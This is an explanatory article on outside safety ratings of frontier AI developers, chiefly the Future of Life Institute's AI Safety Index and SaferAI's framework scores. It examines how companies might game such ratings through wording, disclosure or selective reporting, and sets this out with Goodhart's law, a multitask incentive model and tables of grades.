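# Public safety scorecards of AI developers and the incentive to game ratings

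## What AI safety scorecards are and how a rating can be gamed

An AI safety scorecard is a rating, published by an outside body, of how safely frontier AI developers work. Frontier developers are companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Scorecards use grades, percentages or ranks. They let customers, officials and job-seekers compare companies whose inner workings they cannot see, and they give the companies a reason to want a better rating. A company can improve its rating by working more safely, or it can game the rating by raising its score in ways that do not improve, or that harm, the quality the raters set out to measure.

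There is little direct evidence that frontier developers game their scorecards. The concern comes mostly from how the scorecards work and from fields such as education and medicine, where people have been grading organisations for much longer.

### Who grades the developers, and from what

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index since 2024, in which a panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, gives percentage scores to the safety policies that companies publish. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies reveal about their models. Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unfunded and unaffiliated. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that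 he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, but thought the numbers were much better than nothing. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

These projects share some indicators and evidence. Indicators are the individual items a rating scores, and a domain is a group of indicators graded together. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for one domain from SaferAI and part of its evidence for another from AI Lab Watch. A document written to satisfy one rater therefore has a fair chance of satisfying another.

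In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the study behind SaferAI's scores, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list the readers as regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build products on frontier models. They also expect the rated companies to pay attention, since a poor grade may make recruiting harder or reduce goodwill with regulators. Journalists report the grades too. The Future of Life Institute counts The New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommended the July 2026 edition to business customers as a benchmark of how a vendor governs itself. It also warned that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs, a limitation that is easy to overlook when a company's whole record is reduced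 to a single grade.

Raters work from documents because they have little other evidence. The most important are safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. It typically lists the dangers the company watches for, sets capability thresholds, and describes the protections required when a model crosses one. Developers promised to write these frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and twelve companies later published them. A system card, also called a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

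The organisations under review supply nearly all of this data themselves. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It adds that companies control what they disclose, so a rater can't easily tell a secretive company from an unsafe one. The index also leaves out some important matters. For example, the institute does not grade spending on the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. Benchmarks and investigative journalism fill some gaps. The institute also sends companies a survey, which five of the nine answered in 2026, but those answers are self-reported too.

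### Disclosure, commitment and practice

A safety rating may measure three things. Disclosure is information a company chooses to publish or give to the rater. A commitment is a published statement of what the company will do. Practice is what the company does, whether or not anyone has written it down.

A written framework can make a company's safety practices look better or worse than they are. Stelling and colleagues, who score only the text of frameworks, point out that a company with strong internal practices and sparse documentation may rank below one with weaker practices and clearer documentation. A company may also fail to keep its commitments. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

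A company can score well on whistleblowing and still punish whistleblowers. A whistleblowing policy tells employees how to report danger or wrongdoing and promises to protect those who do. Suppose a company publishes a policy that offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation, but its lawyers then go after the first former employee who speaks up. The company would score high on disclosure and commitment and low only on conduct. An employee who trusted the two high scores could face the same treatment.

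The Future of Life Institute rates disclosure, commitment and practice separately, and Meta comes close to this pattern in the institute's 2026 index. Meta is in the middle on disclosure. Its harassment policy and reporting line are public, but its main whistleblower policy is not, and it described more of its arrangements in the survey. For commitment, the institute rated 29 features of each company's policy from 0 to 10. Meta averaged 4.7, not far behind Anthropic (5.7), Google (5.6) and OpenAI (5.4) and well ahead of everyone else. It got full marks for its ban on retaliation and for protecting employees who report breaches of the safety framework. The evidence on practice includes an emergency arbitration ruling, sought by Meta, that bars its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000. The ruling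 concerns a memoir rather than a report of AI risk, but an employee deciding whether to raise an alarm would probably take it into account.

One of the 29 features was an explicit statement that non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Meta scored zero on this feature, but the average score does not show that.

OpenAI fits the pattern better on disclosure, because it publishes its full policy, but worse on practice, because the evidence is easier to dispute. The reviewers judged its record inconsistent with its policy. In one of the incidents they considered, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned ChatGPT feature, but gave an unrelated reason for the firing.

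Scores for commitments are also easy to raise. All nine companies got zero for monitoring whistleblowers' treatment for a year after an investigation ends. A company could raise that score by adding a sentence to its policy, even if no one did the monitoring. This is an inference from the scoring rule, and the index does not report any company doing this.

The indicator for practice is also imperfect, because its evidence consists largely of lawsuits, leaks and press reports. The institute found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that. A lack of reports may mean that employees are content, that they are afraid to speak up, or that fewer reporters cover the company.

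### Two laws and four kinds of gaming

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem, as a joke, at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had set targets for certain monetary quantities, he recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), and the statistical relationships behind them then broke down, most severely for the quantities the banks had chosen. His law states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity is real rather than a fluke, but depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. So even if companies with detailed safety frameworks have been more careful, that link may weaken once a detailed framework improves a company's grade.

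*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a popular version of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This version omits Goodhart's qualifier "tend to". A measure under pressure can keep part of its value, and people usually want to know how much.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. Goodhart's law implies that readers can no longer learn much about a company's safety from its grade, and Campbell's law adds that pursuing the grade can leave the company less safe than it would have been without one.

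Organisations can game a rating in four ways, and they differ in how much harm they do.

The mildest form of gaming is *better presentation of unchanged practice*. SaferAI gives a lower score to a framework that says "we may consider" a step than to one that says "we will". A company that changes the verb gains points on the day it publishes, even if it changes nothing in the laboratory. The new wording does carry some legal risk, since a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

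*Moving effort from unmeasured to measured work* does more harm, even though it involves no dishonesty and every reported figure may be accurate. The standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who neglects curiosity and clear writing to drill the tested skills. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), suggests that something similar helped cause BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because the company pushed its exploration arm hard for measurable results and safety, which is harder to observe, suffered.

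*Selection of easy cases* raises the score by changing what gets measured. For example, a surgeon might turn away frail patients, or a school might discourage weak pupils, leaving the people who most needed help worse off than before ratings were published. A frontier developer could, in principle, give outside testers its safest model, or run many tests and report only the favorable results.

The last method is *false reporting*. An investigation of the Atlanta public schools found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, where teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Volkswagen's software detected when an emissions test was under way and changed how the car ran until the test ended, so the instruments accurately recorded a result that the car would not achieve on the road.

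### What is not gaming

A developer whose score rises after a bad grade has not necessarily gamed the rating. If it reads its scorecard, appoints an auditor with real powers and gains ten points, the rating has worked. This is true even if the developer appointed the auditor to improve its grade, because the auditor can still find faults. SaferAI publishes its reasons and suggested improvements for every score so that companies can act on them.

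Disclosure needs more careful judgment because it can raise a company's score without any change in its practices. It is useful when it gives outsiders something they can check or act on. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which announced the December 2025 index, Cumming (2025) said that companies' survey answers had given the public critical new information. A published whistleblowing policy lets employees, reporters and regulators look for restrictive terms and hold the company to its promises. Disclosure becomes gaming when a company publishes text that gives readers nothing they can use, or presents it as proof of a practice that does not exist.

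Google's whistleblowing policy is a borderline case. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that companies had improved over time and gave Google's openness about this policy as an example. He has an interest in saying so, because the institute runs the index. By the 2026 edition, Google DeepMind still had no public policy of its own. Google had described its arrangements in the survey, which the institute publishes, and on that basis it scored 5.6 for quality, slightly above OpenAI, whose policy is fully public. Nothing in the record establishes that this openness changed how Google treats an employee who reports a problem. Still, outsiders can now compare Google's conduct with its description, and that seems enough to call it useful disclosure, though the higher score is not evidence of safer work.

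### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the classic explanation of why a well-meaning organisation would shift its effort towards the score. An employer, the principal, wants a worker, the agent, to do several tasks but can reward only what she can measure. The agent divides his attention, giving t₁ to the first task and t₂ to the second, at a personal cost C. The principal gets a benefit B and pays him a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance.

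In the central case, the agent cares only about the total time he works, t₁ + t₂, and not how it is divided between the tasks. He therefore spends each hour on whichever task earns him more, and will work on both only if an extra hour earns him the same on each. Since an extra hour on a task that nobody can measure earns him nothing, the reward for an extra hour on the measured task must also be zero.

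Their illustration is a builder who remodels a house. The client can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and without those the job is worth nothing to her. If she offers any bonus for punctuality, he gives all his attention to finishing on time. If she pays a fixed wage instead, he works the hours he doesn't mind working and, because he is indifferent to how he divides them, follows her wishes. The fixed wage is therefore better for her, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people do some work without a specific reward for it, which seems true of most builders and most safety researchers.

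Away from this extreme the best reward depends on how the tasks interact. When the principal can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all, the model gives

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the marginal cost of work on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 2 rises with effort on it. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should shrink, possibly below zero. If they support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should grow. Much of the argument about scorecards is over whether writing a good safety framework takes people away from safety work (positive C₁₂) or makes that work easier (negative C₁₂).

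Holmström also describes a simpler variant, in which the agent's tasks feed into a single measure but with the wrong weights. A scorecard is close to this case. In an example with invented numbers, a developer splits 10 units of effort between documents, D, and practice, P. Safety is P + 0.2D, because writing a rule down helps a little. The score is 0.7D + 0.3P, because the rater sees mainly documents.

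| Effort on documents | Effort on practice | Score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Each unit moved from practice to documents raises the score by 0.4 and lowers safety by 0.8. A developer that cares only about its score therefore puts everything into documents, which gives it the highest possible score and the least safety.

With several developers, the example also illustrates Goodhart's law. While all of them split their effort evenly, the scorecard is a good guide, because developers with higher scores are also safer. But if one developer with 10 units puts them all into documents while a rival with 12 units keeps splitting evenly, the first scores 7 and the second 6, even though safety is 2 at the first and 7.2 at the second. If every developer switches to documents, the ranking becomes correct again, since those with more effort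 to spend have both higher scores and greater safety. However, each developer's score is then 40% higher than under an even split, and its safety is two-thirds lower.

The example assumes that total effort is fixed, documents and practice draw on the same people, each unit of effort is worth as much as the last, and the developer cares only about the score. Each assumption can mislead. Suppose a developer splits its effort evenly, then hires policy writers to please the raters without taking anyone off safety work. D rises from 5 to 10 while P stays at 5, so the score rises from 5 to 8.5 and safety rises from 6 to 7. If drafting a framework forces executives to settle who may stop a release, then 0.2 is too low a value for documents. If returns diminish, the developer will stop well short of putting all its effort into documents. The example also leaves out verification, which means checking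 the company's claims against evidence the company does not control.

The example is least reliable about motive, because raters don't pay the developers they grade. Any reward for a grade must come through recruits, customers, regulators and the press, and a developer that gains little from these has little reason to move even one unit of effort.

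## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It grades nine companies, which the institute chose in April from the developers near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, making sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is new to the list. DeepSeek had dropped out of the leading group, but the institute kept it for one more edition. In early December 2026, the institute's home page listed no later edition.

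### How the institute arrives at a grade

Staff at the institute first collect evidence on 37 indicators, 35 carried over from the December 2025 edition and two new ones on major safety incidents and military use. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmarks, press reports and a survey the institute emailed to the companies on 20 April. The survey has 35 questions according to the report's method section and 34 according to its appendix. Almost half are about whistleblowing. The rest ask about outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, safety teams and emergency plans. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

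The staff arrange all this in six grading sheets, one for each domain, and send them to seven outside reviewers. Reviewers give each company a letter grade only in the domains that match their expertise. The sheets define each grade in absolute terms. In the existential safety domain, for example, an A requires an evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards, and an F means the company has no credible strategy.

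No formula connects the indicators to the domain grade, so a reviewer who thinks one indicator matters more than all the others can base the grade on it alone. The institute then converts the letter grades to US grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score.

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains, which has some odd effects. Three of the four indicators in Governance and Accountability concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of the overall grade, more than any seven of the ten indicators in Information Sharing combined. The reviewers' discretion helps against gaming because a company can't calculate in advance what a new document will earn, but it also prevents anyone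 else from calculating this afterwards.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
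| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute seems to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it appears as a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below a C+, and it appears as a C in the report's table but as a C+ in the text.

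### What a company can earn by publishing or signing

A company can earn credit on some indicators by publishing or signing something. Others require a practice that the company or someone else has documented, and a few depend on outcomes that outsiders measure or record. The table below sorts all 37 indicators into these three groups. The institute does not classify them this way, and several indicators could go in a different column.

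| Domain | Publishing or signing | Documented practice | Outcome that others measure or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | none | dangerous-capability tests; elicitation; human uplift trials; independent review of tests; outside testing before release; bug bounties | none |
| Current Harms | none | protection of safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; military use | four sets of safety benchmarks (HELM Safety, HELM AIR, TrustLLM, Center for AI Safety); major incidents and response |
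| Safety Frameworks | risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance | none | none |
| Existential Safety | published strategy | internal monitoring and control; technical safety research; support for outside research | none |
| Governance | transparency of whistleblowing policy; quality of that policy | company structure | whistleblowing track record |
| Information Sharing | system prompts; behavior specification; G7 reporting; EU code of practice; Seoul commitments; the institute's survey; superintelligence statement; public statements on extreme risk | incident reporting; policy engagement | none |
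| Total | 15 | 16 | 6 |

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out everything a model can do. A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a company gives its model. A behavior specification describes how the company wants the model to behave.

With equal weights within each domain, publishing and signing would account for about 43% of the overall grade, documented practice for 44% and outcomes for 13%. Elicitation is a borderline case, because the institute scores how openly a company describes its methods. Counting it as publishing and signing would raise that category's share to about 45%. Technical safety research could arguably go there too, since the institute counts papers, but producing papers, such as the 46 credited to Anthropic, requires doing research.

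The whole Safety Frameworks domain, with its four indicators from SaferAI, belongs in the first column because reviewers judge published text in it. Anthropic got the domain's best grade, a B-, although reviewers criticised it for weakening its pledge to pause development.

According to the Future of Life Institute, companies without safety frameworks received some credit in this domain for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". The credit was small. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments but have not published a framework. Z.ai got a D-, partly because it has a dedicated safety team, and Mistral got an F.

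On the Index's web page, the Future of Life Institute recommends ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". For the four companies without a safety framework, the first recommendation is to publish one along with their governance structure. Other recommendations, such as that xAI build a substantial safety team, would be harder to satisfy with documents alone. A useful rater should give this kind of advice, but it also shows companies which points are easiest to earn.

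### The survey and the superintelligence statement

Two indicators in Information Sharing depend on the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the survey, and the other whether it has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the development has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute lists the statement among its projects beneath Cumming's December 2025 announcement.

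The survey indicator is easier to defend because the institute publishes the answers, and some make the company that gave them look worse. OpenAI disclosed that outside safety tests of its model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. It also said that it had no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities about a model too dangerous to release. The institute turned both answers into recommendations. A company trying only to please the raters would probably have left those questions blank, which the survey allows.

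However, the indicator records whether a company submitted the survey, and an incomplete submission counts. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section and is still listed as having responded. Any benefit to Z.ai is hard to see in the results. Alibaba, which submitted nothing, got the same D for Information Sharing and finished 0.01 points behind Z.ai overall.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, sees the response rate as evidence that the Index works. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part showed the companies cared. They may care about safety or about the grade. The institute wants them to care about the grade, since its two-page summary gives "creating reputational pressure" as part of the Index's purpose. The response rate shows that several companies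 think the Index is worth some staff time, but it is little evidence of what they do in the laboratory.

The superintelligence indicator is harder to justify. The grading sheet lists six staff signatories for Anthropic, four for OpenAI and five for Google DeepMind, none of them from the corporate leadership. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed, but the company has not published a safety framework and got an F for Existential Safety.

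Whether the indicator belongs in a safety rating depends on one's view of the statement. To those who believe that building superintelligence soon would be reckless, a chief executive's public support for a ban is relevant, and it gives others a promise to hold the company to. Those who reject that premise will see a campaign group awarding marks for agreement with its campaign. Even on the first view, a chief executive gives up little by signing while no ban is in force, and employees' signatures are better evidence of their own views than of their employer's.

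Neither indicator can change a company's overall score much. With even weights, going from an F to an A+ on both would raise it by about 0.14.

### Implemented tests and measured outcomes

The institute answers the criticism that it grades paperwork by pointing to two domains that cover more than documents. In Risk Assessment, it asks reviewers to consider only assessments that companies have carried out, not those they have promised. Current Harms covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes".

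The defence is largely right for Current Harms, because four of the nine indicators are benchmark results, which a company can't improve by rewording a policy. The domain's ranking also differs from the overall one. Meta comfortably beat Z.ai and Alibaba overall, but it got a D- in this domain while they each got a C-. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. They failed xAI after reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors on a mass scale.

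These outcomes are still incomplete. The institute describes benchmark performance as a floor, and one reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". A developer could also tune a model to do well on a known benchmark, although the report doesn't accuse anyone of this. The incident record partly reflects company size, since a company with billions of users will attract more lawsuits and reporters than a small one with the same safeguards.

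The defence is weaker for Risk Assessment, where the evidence comes mostly from system cards. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral all got an F, and the grading sheet's only entry for each of them on tests of biological and hacking risks is "not mentioned". A company that ran such tests but didn't publish the results would get the same F as one that never ran them, and it could then raise its grade by publishing what it already had.

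Still, a company needs something to publish. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model describes tests of laboratory knowledge and multi-step scientific work. Based on these tests, Meta treated the model without safeguards as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons, and it judged that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Inventing such a report would be a much bigger step than changing "may" to "will" in a framework. Reviewers also found faults despite the polished documents. No company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model under review, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

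The institute admits that it cannot verify company claims, as one answer from Google illustrates. The institute asked in its survey whether the company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Google chose the option saying that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in its documentation. In a note, Google added that the changes were very minor and that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them, and it referred instead to a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. The grading sheet includes the option Google chose but not the note.

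The reviewers had the complete survey and could have spotted this, and Google was open about the discrepancy. But a company that wanted to hide a larger change could choose the same option and leave out the note, and the institute would have no way of finding out.

### The averages without Information Sharing

Each of the top three companies got its highest grade in Information Sharing and its lowest in Existential Safety. The gap is 2.0 grade points at Anthropic, 1.7 at Google DeepMind and 1.4 at OpenAI. One would expect this pattern if companies were putting their effort into disclosure to please raters, but also if nobody knew how to control an AI system much more capable than people, which is the problem the Existential Safety domain covers. Reviewers found that even these three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for extreme risks. A company can publish a system prompt in an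 afternoon, but perhaps no amount of honest effort could earn an A in Existential Safety yet.

As a check, the table below shows the average of the published letter grades for the five domains other than Information Sharing. Its last column includes only the two domains that the institute cites as evidence of practice and outcomes.

| Company | Published score | Average of six letter grades | Without Information Sharing | Risk Assessment and Current Harms only |
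|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 2.15 |

Removing the Information Sharing domain lowers the averages by 0.12 to 0.15 but does not change the order. If only the two domains on practice and outcomes count, Anthropic still leads, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie. Openness therefore raises the leaders' scores a little but does not explain their lead.

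The second column differs from the published scores because of rounding. The institute averages exact domain scores but publishes only letter grades for the domains, and each letter covers a range. If the institute rounds down, a B- can stand for anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0, and an F for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Recomputing the averages from letters therefore lowers them most for companies with many Fs. Mistral drops from 0.33 to 0.12. Z.ai and Alibaba, whose published scores differ by only 0.01, change places.

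Dropping one domain does not remove the effect of disclosure on grades in the others, since reviewers learned about risk assessments, frameworks and internal monitoring mainly from what companies had published. Anthropic may lead because it is safer, because it publishes more for reviewers to read, or both. The Index's best evidence for the safety explanation comes from the benchmarks in Current Harms, the domain in which Anthropic has the highest grade.

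### Meta's whistleblowing policy

In the Governance and Accountability category, Meta's policy and conduct were at odds. Its whistleblowing policy averaged 4.7 out of 10, close to the leaders' scores, while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a memoir about it.

Part of the 4.7 rests on weak evidence. The institute gave Meta full marks for protecting employees who report breaches of its safety framework, but it had to rely on Meta's survey answers, which said that an unpublished whistleblower policy covered such reports. In the same survey, Meta wrote that it was still developing a protocol for reporting these breaches. The existing policy may already give full protection, and the protocol may only add detail, but nobody outside Meta can check this, and the score would be the same if it were untrue.

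The reviewers looked beyond the policy itself and gave Meta a D+ for the domain. The report says that the enforcement of the agreement and other cases of suppressing dissent lowered the grade. The reviewers also had evidence of an earlier US labor board ruling that some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal. The grading sheet advised them to give evidence from the last two years twice the weight of older cases. This is intended to reward companies that reform, but it counted against Meta because the latest ruling was recent.

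This is a strength of using human reviewers. A formula that averaged the four indicators would have let a decent policy offset bad conduct, but a reviewer can decide that the conduct makes the policy less believable. The effect on the final result is still small. If the weights are even, the track record counts for one twenty-fourth of the overall grade, so the best possible record would raise that grade by only 0.18 points over the worst. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in this edition.

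### xAI and the missing survey

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. Meta had been in the opposite position. In December 2025, Fortune reported that it was the only one of the five American companies not to respond, and in the next edition it answered and moved up. One company started answering and rose while another stopped and fell, which makes it tempting to conclude that the institute rewards cooperation.

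The arithmetic does not support this as the main explanation. If xAI had answered every question and received an A+ for Information Sharing instead of a D, its overall score would have risen by at most 0.55, from 0.65 to 1.20, still below Meta's 1.32. Survey answers also inform other domains, so the full effect of not answering could be larger. However, the institute used xAI's answers from the previous survey to score the company's whistleblowing policy, which got 1.0 out of 10.

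Several other problems could each have lowered xAI's grade even if the survey had arrived on time. The reports about sexual images contributed to an F for Current Harms, where the institute had just added indicators on safety incidents and military use. In Risk Assessment, one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including no data on whether its model could automate AI research. xAI's safety framework names nobody with the authority to stop a release, and reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

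Meta may also have risen because it had published a fuller safety framework and a detailed report on Muse Spark, and had extended its bug bounties to catastrophic risks.

Answering the survey might have raised xAI's grade from the F that appeared in headlines to a D-, while leaving it in seventh place. Its overall score was only 0.05 short of the 0.70 needed for a D-. Moving up one step in a single domain, such as from a D to a D+ in Information Sharing, would have been just enough. Weak safety practices could also explain the missing survey, since a company with no safety team has less reason to fill in a survey about safety teams.

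### An advocacy group as a rater

The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they support the kind of law it campaigns for. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation that it described at the time as a multimillion-dollar effort. Its home page lists the campaign beside the Index. The institute also scores companies on their policy engagement. Reviewers credited Anthropic for generally positive engagement and described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to safety regulation.

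The index's main safeguard is its outside panel. The reviewers are unpaid, and the institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They assign the grades, and staff only average them. The institute also publishes the grading sheets, so anyone who suspects it selected the evidence unfairly can check them for omissions.

The safeguard is only partial, because the institute chooses the indicators, gathers the evidence and picks the reviewers. Axios noted that several panel members share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the institute published with the results. Experts without strong views would be hard to find, because people who study these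 risks closely are likely to worry about them. But a panel with a broader range of opinion might well have given higher grades for Existential Safety.

A shared outlook probably affects the level of the grades more than the order, since a strict reviewer is strict with everyone. The exception would be a company whose approach the panel dislikes in principle, and Mistral says it is one. It told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. The complaint has some basis, because companies score higher on one indicator if they prevent customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But open weights do not explain Mistral's last place. Z.ai also releases its models openly and scored more than twice as high, and an open-weight developer can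 still publish a safety framework.

Comparing the grades given by the campaigners on the panel with those given by the other reviewers could test for bias. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies but also prevents outsiders from making the comparison.

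## SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI publishes each score with its supporting quotations and reasoning, so outsiders can check every one. It grades only the text of each company's safety framework, which is much less than the Future of Life Institute grades. Its ratings are therefore useful for studying how much a company could raise its grade by rewriting a document.

### From clause to percentage

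Stelling and colleagues compare each of the twelve published frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

- *Risk identification*: how the company decides which dangers to watch for, looks for unfamiliar ones and works out how they could cause harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation*: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurable thresholds tell it that a model needs more protection.
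- *Risk treatment*: how the company prevents theft and misuse of its models and loss of control over them, and how it checks that these protections keep working.
- *Risk governance*: who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the company and what it tells outsiders.

Each criterion has a checklist of things the framework should contain, and the researchers give more weight to the criteria they consider more important. A framework can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject decently but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

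SaferAI released the ratings in July 2025 and has since revised the paper. The latest version gives these scores:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
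| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

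The low percentages, such as Anthropic's 34%, partly reflect the choice of criteria and do not measure how close a company is to being safe. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and think low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared company policies with 42 practices from *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a British government paper, and the highest-scoring company met 82% of them.

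The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, but version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

### "May" and "will"

SaferAI gives more credit for "will" than for "may", as its criterion on external audits shows. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, got 90%, largely for promising "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". Microsoft got 10%. It wrote that frameworks like its own "highlight the value of learning" from outside review, but it didn't commit to an audit. A year after G42 published its framework, anyone could ask to see the audit, whereas Microsoft's statement contained no promise that it could break.

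The argument for the rule is that a framework should settle, before a danger appears, how a company will respond, so that staff, regulators and the public can object to the plan in advance and later check whether the company followed it. Softer wording makes that check harder, as Google DeepMind's framework shows. Version 2.0 said that the company's safety case, its argument that a model's risks are acceptable, "will be updated" as testing and threat models changed. Under version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company that never updated a safety case would have broken the earlier commitment, but under the new wording it could say that no update had been necessary.

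SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for monitoring its safeguards after this revision, partly because of the verb and partly because the new version dropped a list of the evidence the company would use for monitoring. Google DeepMind still scored 50% on the criterion, the same as Meta.

The fines under California's SB 53 make "will" somewhat more informative than it would be without them, because a company that expects to break a commitment has a reason not to use the word. This effect depends on someone checking compliance, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

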